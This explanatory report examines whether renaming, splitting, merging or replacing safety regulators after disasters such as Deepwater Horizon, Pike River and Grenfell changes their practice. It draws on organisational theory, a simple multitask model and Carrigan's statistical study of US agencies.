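# Does renaming or restructuring a safety regulator after a disaster change how it regulates?

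## What can change when a regulator is reorganised, and how to tell

A safety regulator is a public body that oversees safety in an industry. It decides who may operate, writes or applies the technical rules, inspects, and punishes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does all of this for nuclear power. It had about 4,000 employees and oversaw 100 commercial reactors, according to *Nuclear Power* (2013), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The NRC licenses a reactor for up to 40 years and can renew the licence for 20 more. Its resident inspectors work at the plants, where they observe the control room, walk through the site and check that the company repairs the faults they report. NRC staff grade each finding by risk. Regional offices handle the minor findings. Headquarters helps handle the more serious ones, which can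 lead to a fine, an order to do particular work, or a shutdown. The company remains primarily responsible for running its plant safely.

After a disaster in an industry, people soon suspect the regulator. *Learning from Regulatory Disasters* (Black, 2014) uses the term "regulatory disaster" for a catastrophe caused partly by flaws in the design or working of the regulatory system. People ask why nobody did more to prevent it, the question from which *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret* (Bennear, 2017) starts, and then politicians and the public demand changes. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster* opens with three cases where they did: the financial crisis, the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and a West Virginia mine explosion that killed 29 people. A minister can quickly announce a reorganisation of the regulator. It may address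 a real fault, such as a single agency having conflicting duties. Or it may be symbolic reform, which shows the public that the government is concerned but leaves inspectors working as before.

### Kinds of reorganisation

- Renaming changes a regulator's title and leaves its legal duties, powers, staff and budget alone. In June 2010, two months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the US Interior Secretary gave the Minerals Management Service, the offshore drilling regulator, the new title of Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement.
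- Splitting divides one agency's functions between separate bodies. In 2011 the Interior Department broke up that bureau, so that one successor leased the seabed and another enforced safety.
- Merging folds a regulator into a larger organisation. New Zealand's government had put its mines inspectorate into the Department of Labour before the Pike River coal mine exploded in 2010.
- Transfer moves a regulatory function to a different department or to an existing safety body. In January 2026 the British government took the Building Safety Regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, and placed it under the housing ministry.
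- Replacement abolishes a regulator and creates a new one by statute. Japan did this in 2012, after the Fukushima nuclear accident.

Splitting, merging, transfer and replacement are all forms of restructuring because they change how regulatory work is divided or where in government it is done. A single case can involve more than one of them. The British move was a transfer between departments, but it also needed a new statutory body to take on the work. Cases of renaming alone can be hard to find because a new name tends to come with other changes. The US offshore agency, for example, got a new director within days of its new name.

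### A checklist for describing each case

The label on a reorganisation gives little information about what changed, so it helps to compare eight things before and after: name, place in government, division of functions, legal duty, powers and penalties, money and staff, leadership, and technical rules.

Black's study supports most of the list. It compared the official investigations of five disasters, including Pike River, Deepwater Horizon and the collapse of the Royal Bank of Scotland. Place in government mattered in New Zealand, where the mines inspectorate sat inside a general safety inspectorate within a much larger department that did not concentrate enough on health and safety. The division of functions mattered in the Gulf of Mexico, where the Minerals Management Service both collected drilling royalties and enforced drilling safety, and put revenue first. A gap in legal duty let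 New Zealand officials issue mining licences without considering safety.

Money and staff are recurring factors. After cuts and the merger, New Zealand had two mining inspectors for the whole country. Their managers, who were generalists, restricted trips to North Island mines because the money came from the South Island's budget. Leadership is another factor. In the years before the Royal Bank of Scotland needed rescue, the board of the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's bank regulator, spent very little time on whether banks were sound. Reforms can also remove technical rules. New Zealand's new safety law abolished special mining rules that had been written in response to earlier tragedies.

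There is a statistical estimate for a change in powers and penalties. In 2006 the US Congress created a category of "flagrant" violation for mines, with penalties of up to $220,000 each. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) reports that after a mine was cited for one, injuries fell by 20% and miners' productivity fell by 6%. Mines are probably cited when their safety is unusually poor, so some of the fall in injuries might have happened anyway, but the finding at least concerns a change in what inspectors could do to an operator.

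OECD's *Best Practice Principles*, a guide to the governance of regulators, covers many of the same points under seven headings: role clarity, protection from undue influence, decision-making, accountability, engagement, funding and performance evaluation. Neither these headings nor Black's six causes of disaster include the agency's name, but it belongs on the checklist because governments change it. Formal independence is an uncertain sign of good governance, because the OECD finds good practices both in regulators that are independent bodies and in those that are not. By its count, 87% of energy regulators in its member countries are independent bodies, compared with 50% of air transport regulators.

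The British transfer shows the checklist at work. The government had set up the Building Safety Regulator in 2021 after the Grenfell Tower fire, and a 2022 Act gave it full powers over high-rise buildings. The minister's account of the transfer in Parallel Parliament's *Building Safety Regulator (Establishment of New Body and Transfer of Functions etc.)* (2025), the summary by the trade body FIS (2025) and the legal outline in Designing Buildings' *The Building Safety Regulator new body and transfer of functions* together give these entries:

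| Item | What the transfer did |
|---|---|
| Name | No change |
| Place in government | From HSE to an arm's-length body that the housing ministry sponsors |
| Division of functions | The same functions moved as a block |
| Legal duty | Same duties; amendments replace references to HSE with the new body |
| Powers and penalties | The new body keeps all current powers |
| Money and staff | Same staff and live cases, moving over in stages |
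| Leadership | New board, with a chair and three to eight members, and new committees |
| Technical rules | Not part of the transfer |

The transfer itself changed the regulator's leadership and its place in government. Anyone who expects it to make building control stricter has to explain how those two changes would do that.

### Measuring what regulators do and whether people are safer

Oversight practice consists of a regulator's inspections, investigations, licensing decisions, penalties, rule-making and publication. Safety outcomes are the accidents, deaths and releases of dangerous material in the industry. A reorganisation could change practice without making anyone safer, and outcomes could improve even if the regulator has changed nothing.

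The obvious measure of practice is the number of violations that inspectors record. It is also treacherous, because more citations may mean stricter inspectors or worse operators. The count depends on three quantities:

recorded violations = inspections × violations present at each inspection × share that inspectors detect

The number of recorded violations may stay almost the same even when operators and inspectors both get much better. Suppose that before a reform there are 10 violations at each inspection and inspectors catch 40% of them, so they record 4. After the reform there are 7 violations and inspectors catch 60%, so they record an average of 4.2. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein 1989) addresses this problem with data from more than a thousand NRC inspections. It uses models that allow for violations the inspectors missed, and examines how detection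 rates varied.

The number of findings recorded can vary widely within a single agency. GAO compared the NRC's four regional offices from 2000 to 2012. All four worked under the same law and the same commission, yet Region IV recorded over 2.6 times as many minor findings per reactor as Region II. Region IV also had the fewest inspection hours, which counts against NRC officials' suggestion that inspection hours might explain such differences. Serious findings differed less between regions, which makes them a somewhat more reliable measure, though they were only about a tenth of the total.

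Other measures are also hard to interpret. A count of inspections leaves out what the inspectors looked at. At Pike River, they visited the site but did not audit the company's wider safety systems. Fines can fall because companies have become more candid, since the NRC normally imposes none when a company finds its own violation and corrects it promptly and thoroughly. Housing Today's *New body under MHCLG ‘first step towards single construction regulator’* records that, before the British transfer, builders complained of slow "gateway 2" approvals, the consent that a high-rise project needs before construction starts. Quicker approvals might reflect more staff or less scrutiny. A lack of new rules may also result from outside opposition. Black recounts that the Minerals Management Service tried more than once to require a safety case, a document in which the operator must show that it has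 identified and controlled its major hazards, but the industry, Congress and the White House budget office blocked it.

A reorganisation can also change what gets recorded. *Reforms as Experiments* (Campbell, 1969), a classic paper on judging public programmes, gives the example of Orlando Wilson's reorganisation of the Chicago police. Recorded petty thefts rose sharply, while recorded homicides barely changed. The thefts rose because Wilson had also reformed the record-keeping, and officers began to log complaints that would previously have gone unrecorded.

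Outcomes such as deaths are harder to reclassify than minor findings, but the accidents that happen often enough to produce useful statistics are mostly not the kind that lead to a public inquiry. The investigators of the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England warned that attention to everyday occupational safety can undermine the control of major hazards. Injury rates can therefore fall while the risk of an explosion grows. Rates also depend on a denominator, such as hours worked or wells drilled, which may itself change after a disaster.

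### Why before and after is not enough

In 1955 Connecticut had a record 324 traffic deaths, and Governor Abraham Ribicoff began a severe crackdown on speeding. The next year there were 284 deaths, and he credited the programme with saving 40 lives. Campbell disputed this because in any series that fluctuates, the year after a record high will on average be lower, whatever anyone does. This is called regression to the mean. The record had very likely prompted the crackdown, so part of the fall was to be expected anyway. Campbell then compared Connecticut with four similar states. Deaths fell there too in 1956, but Connecticut's kept falling faster over the next few years, and he concluded that the crackdown had done some good beyond what regression to the mean would explain.

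Regression to the mean is only part of the difficulty in judging a reorganisation that follows a disaster, because the disaster itself also changes behaviour. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) found that accident rates were 18–80% lower at mines in the same state in the second year after a disaster, defined as an accident with five or more deaths. Even an 18% fall would be a respectable result for a reform. An earlier version of the study found that government inspections and penalties also rose after fatalities.

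These effects may not last. Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, studied whether American coal mines learn from disasters. According to his university's summary, BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon*, a fatal accident cut the likelihood of another by about 85%, but the effect was gone after five years. A new agency that opened a year after a disaster would spend its first years regulating an industry that was probably at its most cautious, and could look like a failure as that caution wore off.

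A regulator can also change its practice without being replaced. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC kept its name and its place in government. It expanded its resident inspector programme to at least two inspectors at each plant, as GAO describes, and began publishing its conclusions about companies' performance in periodic reports. The industry founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in the same year. If Congress had also replaced the NRC in 1979, people would probably have attributed all these changes to the new regulator.

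Bundled reform, a reorganisation that arrives together with new laws, powers, money or leaders, makes it hard to tell what caused any later change. The Building Safety Regulator is a current case. The government's announcement, *BSR becomes standalone body in landmark step towards single construction regulator* (2026), links the regulator's new status to an "operational reset" with an Innovation Unit and new efficiency measures. It describes delivery as already improving on the day of the transfer. If approvals speed up during 2026, the reset is at least as likely to be the cause as the transfer.

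Industry activity changes too. If companies drill fewer wells after a spill, there will probably be fewer blowouts under any regulator. A comparison group would help account for this, but a country usually has only one regulator for each hazard. Campbell could test the Connecticut crackdown because other states had not copied it. A national reorganisation affects every region, so researchers must compare countries or wait for a natural experiment, in which an event changes conditions for some organisations but not for similar ones. Campbell also warned that a single before-and-after series can reveal only abrupt and decisive changes, which rules out a transfer whose staff move over in stages.

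### How little a quiet decade proves

The rarity of the worst accidents makes it harder still to tell whether a reform has worked. The following calculation is the writer's own and uses invented rates. Suppose that major accidents in an industry happen at random, on average once in 20 years. The probability of none in *t* years is then e^(−*t*/20). For ten years that is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, without any reform. Even if a reform halved the rate to one accident in 40 years, the probability of none in ten years would rise only to e^(−0.25), or about 78%.

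The two figures are close, so a quiet decade is only weak evidence that the reform worked. Someone who thought it equally likely that the reform had halved the accident rate or had done nothing should move only to about 56% in favour of its having halved the rate. Without any reform, the chance of having no accidents falls to 5% only after about 60 years. An accident is also weak evidence that the reform failed, because the chance of at least one in the decade is 39% without the reform and still 22% if it halved the rate. These calculations also assume that accidents happen at random, which makes the test look stronger than it may be. If caution after a disaster suppresses accidents for a few years, as Madsen's result suggests for coal mines, a quiet spell becomes more likely under any regulator.

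To tell whether a regulator's practice has changed, one has to examine it directly. Inspection hours, graded findings, licence refusals and fines accumulate every month, so a change in them can show within a year or two if someone counts them the same way before and after the reorganisation.

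## Why reorganisation might or might not change behaviour

Political scientists, sociologists and economists disagree about whether reorganising an agency changes what its staff do. Sceptics think an organisation chart is a poor guide to daily work, so redrawing it satisfies the public without changing that work. Others think the chart matters because it determines which goals employees have to balance and how much any one official knows about a company. Most of this argument concerns organisations in general, so it should be applied to safety regulators with some care. In *Structuring Regulators*, Carrigan and Poole (2015) reviewed the research on how governments design regulators and concluded that structure affects performance without fully determining it, and that every design solves some problems and creates others.

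### The argument that reorganisation is symbolic

The political form of the argument goes back to Murray Edelman's *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). Carrigan and Poole cite it for the claim that politicians sometimes care less about how a policy works than about how voters receive the law, and they extend the claim to the structure of agencies. By this reasoning, voters who demand action after an industrial disaster can see a new agency, but hardly any of them will learn how long its inspectors spend on a drilling rig. A politician who wants credit therefore has good reason to announce the agency but little reason to pay for longer inspections. Even a sincere politician may support a law that fails, because few legislators have the expertise to design one that achieves its purpose.

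Voters may be able to learn more about a regulator's work than this argument assumes, because unions, insurers and auditors follow inspections and can tell them what they find. A minister may also fear being in office when the next disaster happens. Symbolic reform is therefore most likely where few outsiders follow the regulator's work and ministers expect to have left their posts before anything goes wrong.

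There is also a sociological explanation of how an agency's structure can differ from its work for years without anyone setting out to deceive the public. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued for it roughly as follows:

1. An organisation's formal structure (its offices, job titles, goals and written policies) is one thing and its day-to-day work is another.
2. Laws, professions and public opinion favour certain structures. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not they improve its work.
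3. These structures often fit the work badly, because the rules behind them are general and the work varies from case to case.
4. Managers who forced the work to match the structure, and then checked, would only create a public record of the mismatch. So they let the two drift apart and keep evaluation of their own organisation to a minimum.

This drift is called "decoupling". One of Meyer and Rowan's examples is the No Smoking sign, which protects a building's owner from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Outsiders such as boards of trustees, accrediting bodies and government agencies help to maintain the gap, because they tend to accept an organisation's credentials at face value rather than take the trouble to check them.

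A safety regulator seems likely to decouple its formal structure from its daily work. Meyer and Rowan count government bureaucracies among the organisations whose output is difficult to appraise, and major accidents are too rare for anyone to judge a regulator by them. After a disaster damages the regulator's legitimacy, a new bureau with "safety" in its title can restore some of it while the inspectors keep using the same checklists. Meyer and Rowan also noted that promising reform makes an organisation's current structure look illegitimate. That may be one reason why governments that have publicly criticised a regulator feel they must replace it quickly.

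The paper is theoretical. Meyer and Rowan illustrated it mainly with schools, hospitals and businesses, and suggested tests for others to carry out. Their theory allows more room for real change than sceptics usually acknowledge. They thought that the right label could turn an activity into a valued service and win the commitment of staff. They also argued that employees who publicly support the official structure commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. So a new name might raise effort even if the formal procedures remain for show. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society badly overall.

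*Organizing Political Life* (March and Olson, 1983) offers sceptics historical evidence. It examined twelve attempts at comprehensive reorganisation of American government in the twentieth century, which a later re-examination of the study, *James G. March and management history*, dates to between 1904 and 1980. None seemed to have had a major effect on administrative costs, efficiency or control. The attempts frustrated presidents, yet later politicians kept reviving the idea. March and Olson concluded that the rhetoric and ritual of reorganisation serve to affirm a view of life at least as much as to support decisions. In their account, the short-run result depends heavily on who is paying attention at the time.

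The twelve disappointing attempts are a reason to expect less of the next one, but they were efforts to rearrange administration on a grand scale, which March and Olson note are only a small fraction of administrative changes. Splitting one drilling regulator is a much narrower job. A government's costs and a regulator's behaviour are also different outcomes, since a reform could leave costs unchanged and still double the time that inspectors spend at a mine. The repeated revival of the idea doesn't show that its supporters only want a symbol, because each new president may sincerely expect to do better than the last.

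### The argument that structure is a real instrument

The political scientist Terry Moe, writing in 1989 and 1990, also began with politicians' motives but concluded that structure matters a great deal. As Carrigan and Poole summarise this line of work, politicians know that their opponents may soon hold power, so they protect their policies through an agency's structure, which is harder to reverse than a single decision. Some also want an agency to be weak and deliberately design it to be inefficient, because an agency that cannot act quickly or decisively is easier to control. On this view, a reorganisation can change how a regulator carries out oversight, though it may well make the regulator less effective.

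Even if Edelman was right about why politicians reorganise agencies, a reform made partly for show can still have consequences. The creation of the US Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 2001 is an example. Carrigan and Poole recount research by Cohen and colleagues (2006), who argue that the department owed more to political manoeuvring than to any attempt at efficiency. President George W. Bush first opposed it and later supported it, partly to avoid being on the wrong side of an important political fight. He gave the agencies that moved into it new security duties without raising their budgets, so they had less to spend on their older programmes.

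Structure may also affect how an agency's staff work. Public administration scholars call the leeway staff have in deciding which of several goals comes first "priority goal ambiguity". Employees with several goals spend time working out what their superiors want. They also find it harder to connect their effort to a measurable result, and experiments on goal-setting suggest that this weakens motivation. The former US Immigration and Naturalization Service had to find and remove illegal immigrants while helping foreign farm workers to enter, and its staff had low morale. Carrigan's regressions are consistent with this, as American regulators that also have non-regulatory duties perform worse on average. Dividing such an agency gives each part a single purpose and may make its activities easier for elected politicians to follow.

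Economists give another reason for splitting regulators, which is to prevent capture, where a regulator serves the industry instead of the public. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) uses a mathematical model of self-interested regulators who may make secret deals with a company. In this model, dividing tasks and sources of information among several regulators leaves each with less discretion to make wasteful deals. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) explains that each regulator then has only part of the information about the company, and that bargaining under this uncertainty produces worse deals for both sides.

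Hiriart and colleagues adapted the idea to safety. In their model, a company decides whether to take costly precautions that make an accident less likely. An official may inspect the company beforehand or investigate after an accident, and the company may pay the official to hide what the inspection finds. They assume that the cost of hiding a payment rises faster than the payment itself. As an illustration not taken from the paper, suppose that hiding a payment of size x costs x². One payment of 2 costs 4 to hide, but two payments of 1 cost 2 in total. An official who deals with the company both before and after an accident can therefore spread payments over more situations and hide them more cheaply. If a different body investigates accidents, the inspector can safely take money only in situations where the investigator will not discover it. Corrupt deals then become more expensive, so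 the government can prevent them at lower cost and uses both inspection and investigation more.

Hiriart and colleagues give two real-world examples, one of separating functions and one of combining them. Canada's Department of Transport used to set aviation safety standards, run airports and air traffic control, license airlines and crews, and investigate crashes. The government then gave investigations to an independent Canadian Aviation Safety Board. The US Department of Energy, which manages radioactive waste from old uranium mines and munitions sites, merged an office that wrote safety guidance with one that conducted safety oversight. Hiriart and colleagues doubted that this merger was wise. They offered both cases as illustrations and did not measure what happened afterwards.

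In these models, dividing an agency helps by making corrupt deals harder, so they don't support dividing one whose officials are honest. The benefit also depends on which functions are separated. A government that moved the promotion of an industry to another body but left inspection and accident investigation together would get none of the benefit that Hiriart and colleagues describe. Neither would one that transferred all of a regulator's functions together, as Britain did with its Building Safety Regulator.

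Separating regulators also has drawbacks in economic theory. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, modelled two regulators of one company and found that separation reduced the profit the company could make from its private information, but also reduced economic efficiency. In a 1993 model by Shleifer and Vishny, several officials each demand their own bribe and the total becomes excessive. Hiriart and colleagues find this model more convincing for countries with weak institutions.

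### A simple model of two jobs in one agency

Whether an agency should do two jobs at once is part of a broader problem that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed in 1991. Carrigan and Poole draw two lessons from their work. The first is that staff neglect a task whose results are hard to measure when they also have one that is easy to measure. The American workplace safety regulator, for example, has traditionally spent much more time on rules about accidents than on rules about long-term health risks, because accidents are easier to identify. The second lesson is that tasks that help each other usually belong in the same organisation.

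The version below is the writer's own illustration, with invented numbers. One agency puts effort *p* into promoting an industry and effort *s* into safety. Politicians and the public reward each unit of promotion with *a* and each unit of safety with *b*, where the rewards include budgets, praise and better careers. The agency chooses *p* and *s* to maximise

a·p + b·s − ½(p² + s² + 2g·p·s)

The part after the minus sign is the cost of effort, and the number *g*, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how the two jobs affect each other. If *g* is positive they compete, perhaps because the same engineers have to do both. If *g* is negative they help each other, perhaps because the geological data that one office collects for leasing is useful to inspectors in another. The agency does best when one more unit of either kind of effort earns exactly what it costs:

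a = p + g·s

b = s + g·p

Solving these equations gives the amount of safety effort:

s = (b − g·a) / (1 − g²)

A separate safety agency has no promotion to do, so it maximises b·s − ½s² by choosing s = b. With a = 1, the table shows safety effort before and after a split, first when safety earns a moderate reward and then when political interest in it has faded.

| Do the jobs compete? | Reward for safety | Combined agency | Separate safety agency |
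|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (g = 0.5) | b = 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| No, they help each other (g = −0.5) | b = 0.6 | 1.47 | 0.6 |
| Yes (g = 0.5) | b = 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| No, they help each other (g = −0.5) | b = 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

(The formula gives a negative number in the third row, which means that the combined agency does no safety work at all.)

With these rewards, a split raises safety effort when *g* is positive and lowers it when *g* is negative. So people who disagree about a split may be disagreeing about whether the two jobs compete. That happened after the financial crisis, when critics said the Federal Reserve had neglected bank supervision because monetary policy came first. Ben Bernanke, its chair, told Congress in 2010 that each job improved the other. He had an obvious interest in keeping both, but his argument is reasonable and can easily be right in the model.

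The lower half of the table shows what happens after the public loses interest. A split protects safety work from competition with promotion, but it cannot make politicians care about safety, and a separate agency that gets little reward for safety work does little of it. Its level of 0.1 is still higher than that of a combined agency in which the jobs compete, but far lower than the government presumably promised when it created the agency.

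If the jobs compete, raising the reward for safety from 0.6 to 0.95 would bring a combined agency's safety effort to 0.6, the same level as a split would. Managers can also keep the jobs apart inside one agency through separate chains of command, separate offices or staff with different professional backgrounds. If that brings *g* close to zero, safety effort is already about equal to *b* and a formal split adds almost nothing. It is therefore worth checking how much contact the two groups of staff had before blaming an accident on their being in the same agency.

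In the formula, renaming the regulator has no effect. Moving it to another department has no effect either, unless the new minister rewards safety work differently, which would change *b*.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out inspectors' habits and has an agency adjust instantly to its rewards. Carrigan and Poole describe how the US Forest Service kept scattered rangers focused on timber production for decades through its hiring, training and transfers. Staff with that kind of background would probably bring their habits to a new agency. New duties can also change habits, sometimes for the worse. When Congress gave the Social Security Administration the job of judging disability claims, its employees had to become much more adversarial towards the public.

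A change of leadership can also alter how an agency regulates, without any reorganisation. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan appointed Michael Connolly, who was sympathetic to business, as general counsel of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work. The commission's litigation fell almost immediately and rose just as abruptly when he left. When a new agency and a new director arrive together, it is therefore hard to attribute the changes that follow to the agency's structure.

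Reorganisation can also cause problems. In *Another Reorganization*, a Knowledge at Wharton article about companies, the management scholar Peter Cappelli argues that changing who reports to whom achieves little by itself and can be very disruptive. He thinks it has to come with changes in things like pay, promotion and training. Government agencies have similar problems. During a reorganisation of the US State Department, groups of staff worked under different appraisal systems, and some resented what they saw as a smaller role. Splitting an agency can also lead to duplicated work and disputes over who is in charge. In the first year or two after a disaster, reorganising a safety regulator would probably cause experienced inspectors to leave and make companies unsure whom to call.

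A new name might change how a regulator behaves by affecting recruitment, its reputation or how staff see their job. An engineer who wants to prevent explosions may be more willing to apply to a safety authority than to a leasing office. The best evidence of such an effect in Carrigan and Poole's review is Sharon Gilad's (2015) comparison of two bank regulators before the financial crisis. Both had to protect consumers and keep banks sound, and both came under pressure to do more for consumers. The Bank of Israel's supervisors saw themselves as guardians of sound banking and resisted. Britain's Financial Services Authority, which wanted to be a world-class regulator and had no particular loyalty to either job, moved substantial resources to consumer protection and neglected the soundness of banks. The comparison suggests that an agency's self-image can influence its priorities, but it doesn't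 show that a government can change that self-image by renaming the agency.

Structure may also be a result of political preferences and have little effect of its own. Central banks are the best-studied case. Countries with independent central banks tend to have lower inflation, but in the richer countries low inflation often came before independence. Carrigan and Poole suggest that whatever makes a country want an independent central bank may matter more than the legal rules that follow. Likewise, a country that is angry about an oil spill will both create a new regulator and reward strict inspection, so inspections might have become stricter even under the old regulator.

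### What evidence would count against each argument

These arguments are useful only if records of inspections, penalties and licences could prove them wrong. The table shows what each argument implies for a regulator after a disaster. These implications are this report's own inferences, because most of the theorists were not writing about safety regulators.

| Argument | What should happen | What would count against it |
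|---|---|---|
| Symbolic reform and decoupling | The name and chart change, inspections and penalties stay much the same, and the agency avoids outside evaluation | A lasting change in practice without new money, powers or leaders |
| Structural politics | Practice moves in the direction that the winning politicians wanted, including towards weaker oversight | Agencies that politicians designed to be weak act as firmly as the rest |
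| Priority goal ambiguity | After a split, staff are clearer about their priorities and perform better | Staff are equally confused afterwards, or were never confused |
| Separation against collusion | A split helps most where officials had close dealings with companies, and accident investigations become more frequent | The benefit is just as large where nobody had reason to suspect capture |
| Multitask model | A split raises safety work where the jobs competed, lowers it where they helped each other, and loses force as political interest fades | Safety work rises even where the jobs had helped each other, with the reward for it unchanged |

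Structural politics is the hardest of these theories to test. Almost any result can look like what somebody wanted, so a researcher has to establish what the winning side was trying to achieve before looking at what the agency did. Decoupling has a similar weakness, because a defender of the theory can attribute any improvement to the money or the new director that came with the reform, rather than to the new structure.

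Inspections might increase for two years after a split and then decline. A sceptic would say that the reform was for show, but the multitask model predicts the same pattern if the reward for safety fades. If the reform was only symbolic, inspections should eventually fall to the level that the old agency would have reached by then, whereas they should settle somewhat above it if the old agency's jobs had competed. Researchers can estimate the old agency's level only by comparison with a similar regulator that was not split.

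A change of name alone would be the easiest case to interpret. It alters nobody's duties, information or rewards, so it should have no effect according to the arguments about goals, collusion and competing jobs. If inspections rose and stayed higher, or if better-qualified people began applying to work at the regulator, the most likely explanation would be Meyer and Rowan's point that labels can win people's commitment.

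## Statistical studies of regulators' structure

Politicians who split a regulator after a disaster usually assume that it did its safety work badly because it had another job. In his dissertation, *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2012) used data on 144 US federal agencies to test whether agencies with more than one job perform worse. He wrote it after critics had blamed regulators' mixed duties for the financial crisis, the Gulf oil spill and the Fukushima meltdown. People may mistake such memorable disasters for a general pattern, so he wanted a sample of agencies that had not been chosen because something went wrong.

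### Agencies with one job and agencies with two

Carrigan measured performance with the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which the White House's Office of Management and Budget ran under President George W. Bush. Between 2002 and 2008 the office's examiners, working with the agencies, graded nearly every federal programme on its design, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the results grade, which reflects how far a programme met its goals. He matched 1,062 programmes to the agencies that ran them and gave each agency a score from 0 to 100 by averaging its programmes' grades, with more weight for better-funded programmes.

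The ratings also sorted programmes by type. Carrigan called an agency a "multiple-purpose regulator" if it had at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind. He also used a question from the government's staff survey that asked employees whether they knew how their work related to the agency's goals and priorities.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew |
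|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The multiple-purpose regulators scored about 9 points below all the other agencies taken together. The gap was 9.5 points when Carrigan controlled for each agency's budget and for how liberal or conservative experts thought it was, and it was still 9.5 when he compared agencies within the same department. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 3.6 that implies a range of roughly 2 to 17 points. The first of these regressions also explains only 11% of the variation in scores, so an agency's structure helps little in predicting its score.

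Pure regulators did better still, but there were only 11 of them. Their average was 15 points above that of the multiple-purpose regulators, which puts the latter about 24% lower. (The Cato Institute's review of Carrigan's later book has 32%, which is the same gap as a percentage of the smaller number.)

The regulatory programmes of multiple-purpose agencies scored about as poorly as their other programmes, averaging 49.0 against 48.2. This fits badly with critics' claim after the oil spill that the offshore regulator had sacrificed safety to its other work. If that were the usual pattern, the regulatory programmes should have scored worse. Carrigan repeated the comparison for six other kinds of programme, such as grants, loans and research. Only one of them, services that federal employees deliver directly, showed a clear penalty for being combined with other work, so the problem wasn't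 mixing different kinds of work in general.

Staff confusion about goals explained only a small part of the gap. Carrigan found slightly more uncertainty about goals in multiple-purpose regulators, as the theory of priority goal ambiguity predicts, but adding the survey answers to his regression only shrank the gap from 9.5 points to 8.2. When he compared agencies within the same department, the survey answers explained almost nothing and the gap did not change. One survey question may be a poor measure of confusion, but Carrigan considered that possibility at length and thought it unlikely to change his conclusions.

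### Why the gap does not show that a split would help

Carrigan compared different agencies over roughly the same period and did not follow any agency through a split, so the 9.5 points don't show what an agency would gain from being broken up. The ratings wouldn't have let him follow one, because the budget office graded only some of the programmes in any one year. In his dissertation, he still comes close to claiming such a gain when he describes the regressions as suggesting that separation raises performance by 20%.

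Agencies that combine two functions may score lower because their fields are harder to oversee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that offshore drilling is so hard to oversee that any agency in charge of it would score 48, whether or not it also sold leases, while agencies in easier fields score 57. If Congress tends to combine functions in the harder fields, a comparison across agencies will show a 9-point penalty for combining them, but splitting the drilling agency would produce two agencies that each score 48.

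Carrigan addressed a related objection, that poor performance leads to reorganisation rather than the other way round. He pointed out that if politicians break up the worst multiple-purpose agencies, the better ones will remain in the data, so the true penalty may be larger than his estimate. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't address differences in the difficulty of agencies' work, which controls for budget and department are unlikely to capture fully.

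The ratings themselves are a further weakness. Agencies with more conservative reputations scored higher under a conservative president. A difference in reputation about as large as that between the Departments of Labor and the Interior was associated with 11 more points, which exceeds the estimated effect of structure. Carrigan adjusted for this, but it suggests that the examiners were grading something besides performance. PART also graded agencies against goals, and a regulator can meet its goals without being strict or even useful. If it aimed to carry out 500 inspections and did so, it could get a good grade even if those inspections missed every serious fault.

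In later work, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Carrigan (2018) found that agencies with more programmes performed worse largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people. An agency that sells drilling leases to oil companies and then inspects their rigs has this conflict, but one that inspects rigs and maps earthquakes does not. Whether an agency's duties conflict is therefore a better guide for reformers than how many it has, and many agencies with several jobs can be left alone.

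Carrigan produced the best-known evidence that multiple-purpose regulators do worse, but he did not conclude that governments should separate the jobs wherever they conflict. The article warns that after separation, goals may be neglected or agencies may fail to coordinate, which may undo the benefit. His 2017 book, also called *Structured to Fail?*, argues that one agency with conflicting goals can still do better than two agencies with one goal each, because the work may require close cooperation. He made the same case with a formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2018). This is the case in the multitask model set out earlier where the two jobs help each other.

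### Bodies that governments reorganise again and again

Carrigan's data do not cover the disruption caused by the reorganisation itself. That disruption may build up if a government keeps restructuring the same body. Jan Wynen, Koen Verhoest and Bjorn Kleizen, of the University of Antwerp, have studied this problem, notably among Flemish public bodies. They examine how an organisation's whole history of structural reform, rather than one event, relates to its culture and to how its managers see their position.

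Governments often justify restructuring by saying that public bodies must adapt to a changing world. Adapting requires a culture open to new ideas, and *More reforms, less innovation?* (Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen, 2017) examined how a series of reforms over a body's lifetime affects that culture. *Structural reform histories and perceptions of organizational autonomy* (Kleizen, Verhoest and Wynen, 2018) examined how much freedom senior managers feel they have to decide policy strategy. Governments often create semi-autonomous bodies to give managers this freedom, and the concern is that managers may come to feel they have less of it if ministers keep restructuring the body.

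The group's later papers are blunter. The University of Antwerp's list of them under the heading "repetitive reform" includes a 2019 panel study of "the damaging effect of intense reform sequences" and a 2020 paper on how repeated reform makes organisations pay more attention to political signals. The second effect could be good or bad in a safety regulator. Politicians want strict inspection just after a disaster, but ten years later they may want cheap fuel or faster building, and a regulator that pays close attention to them would probably adjust to that too.

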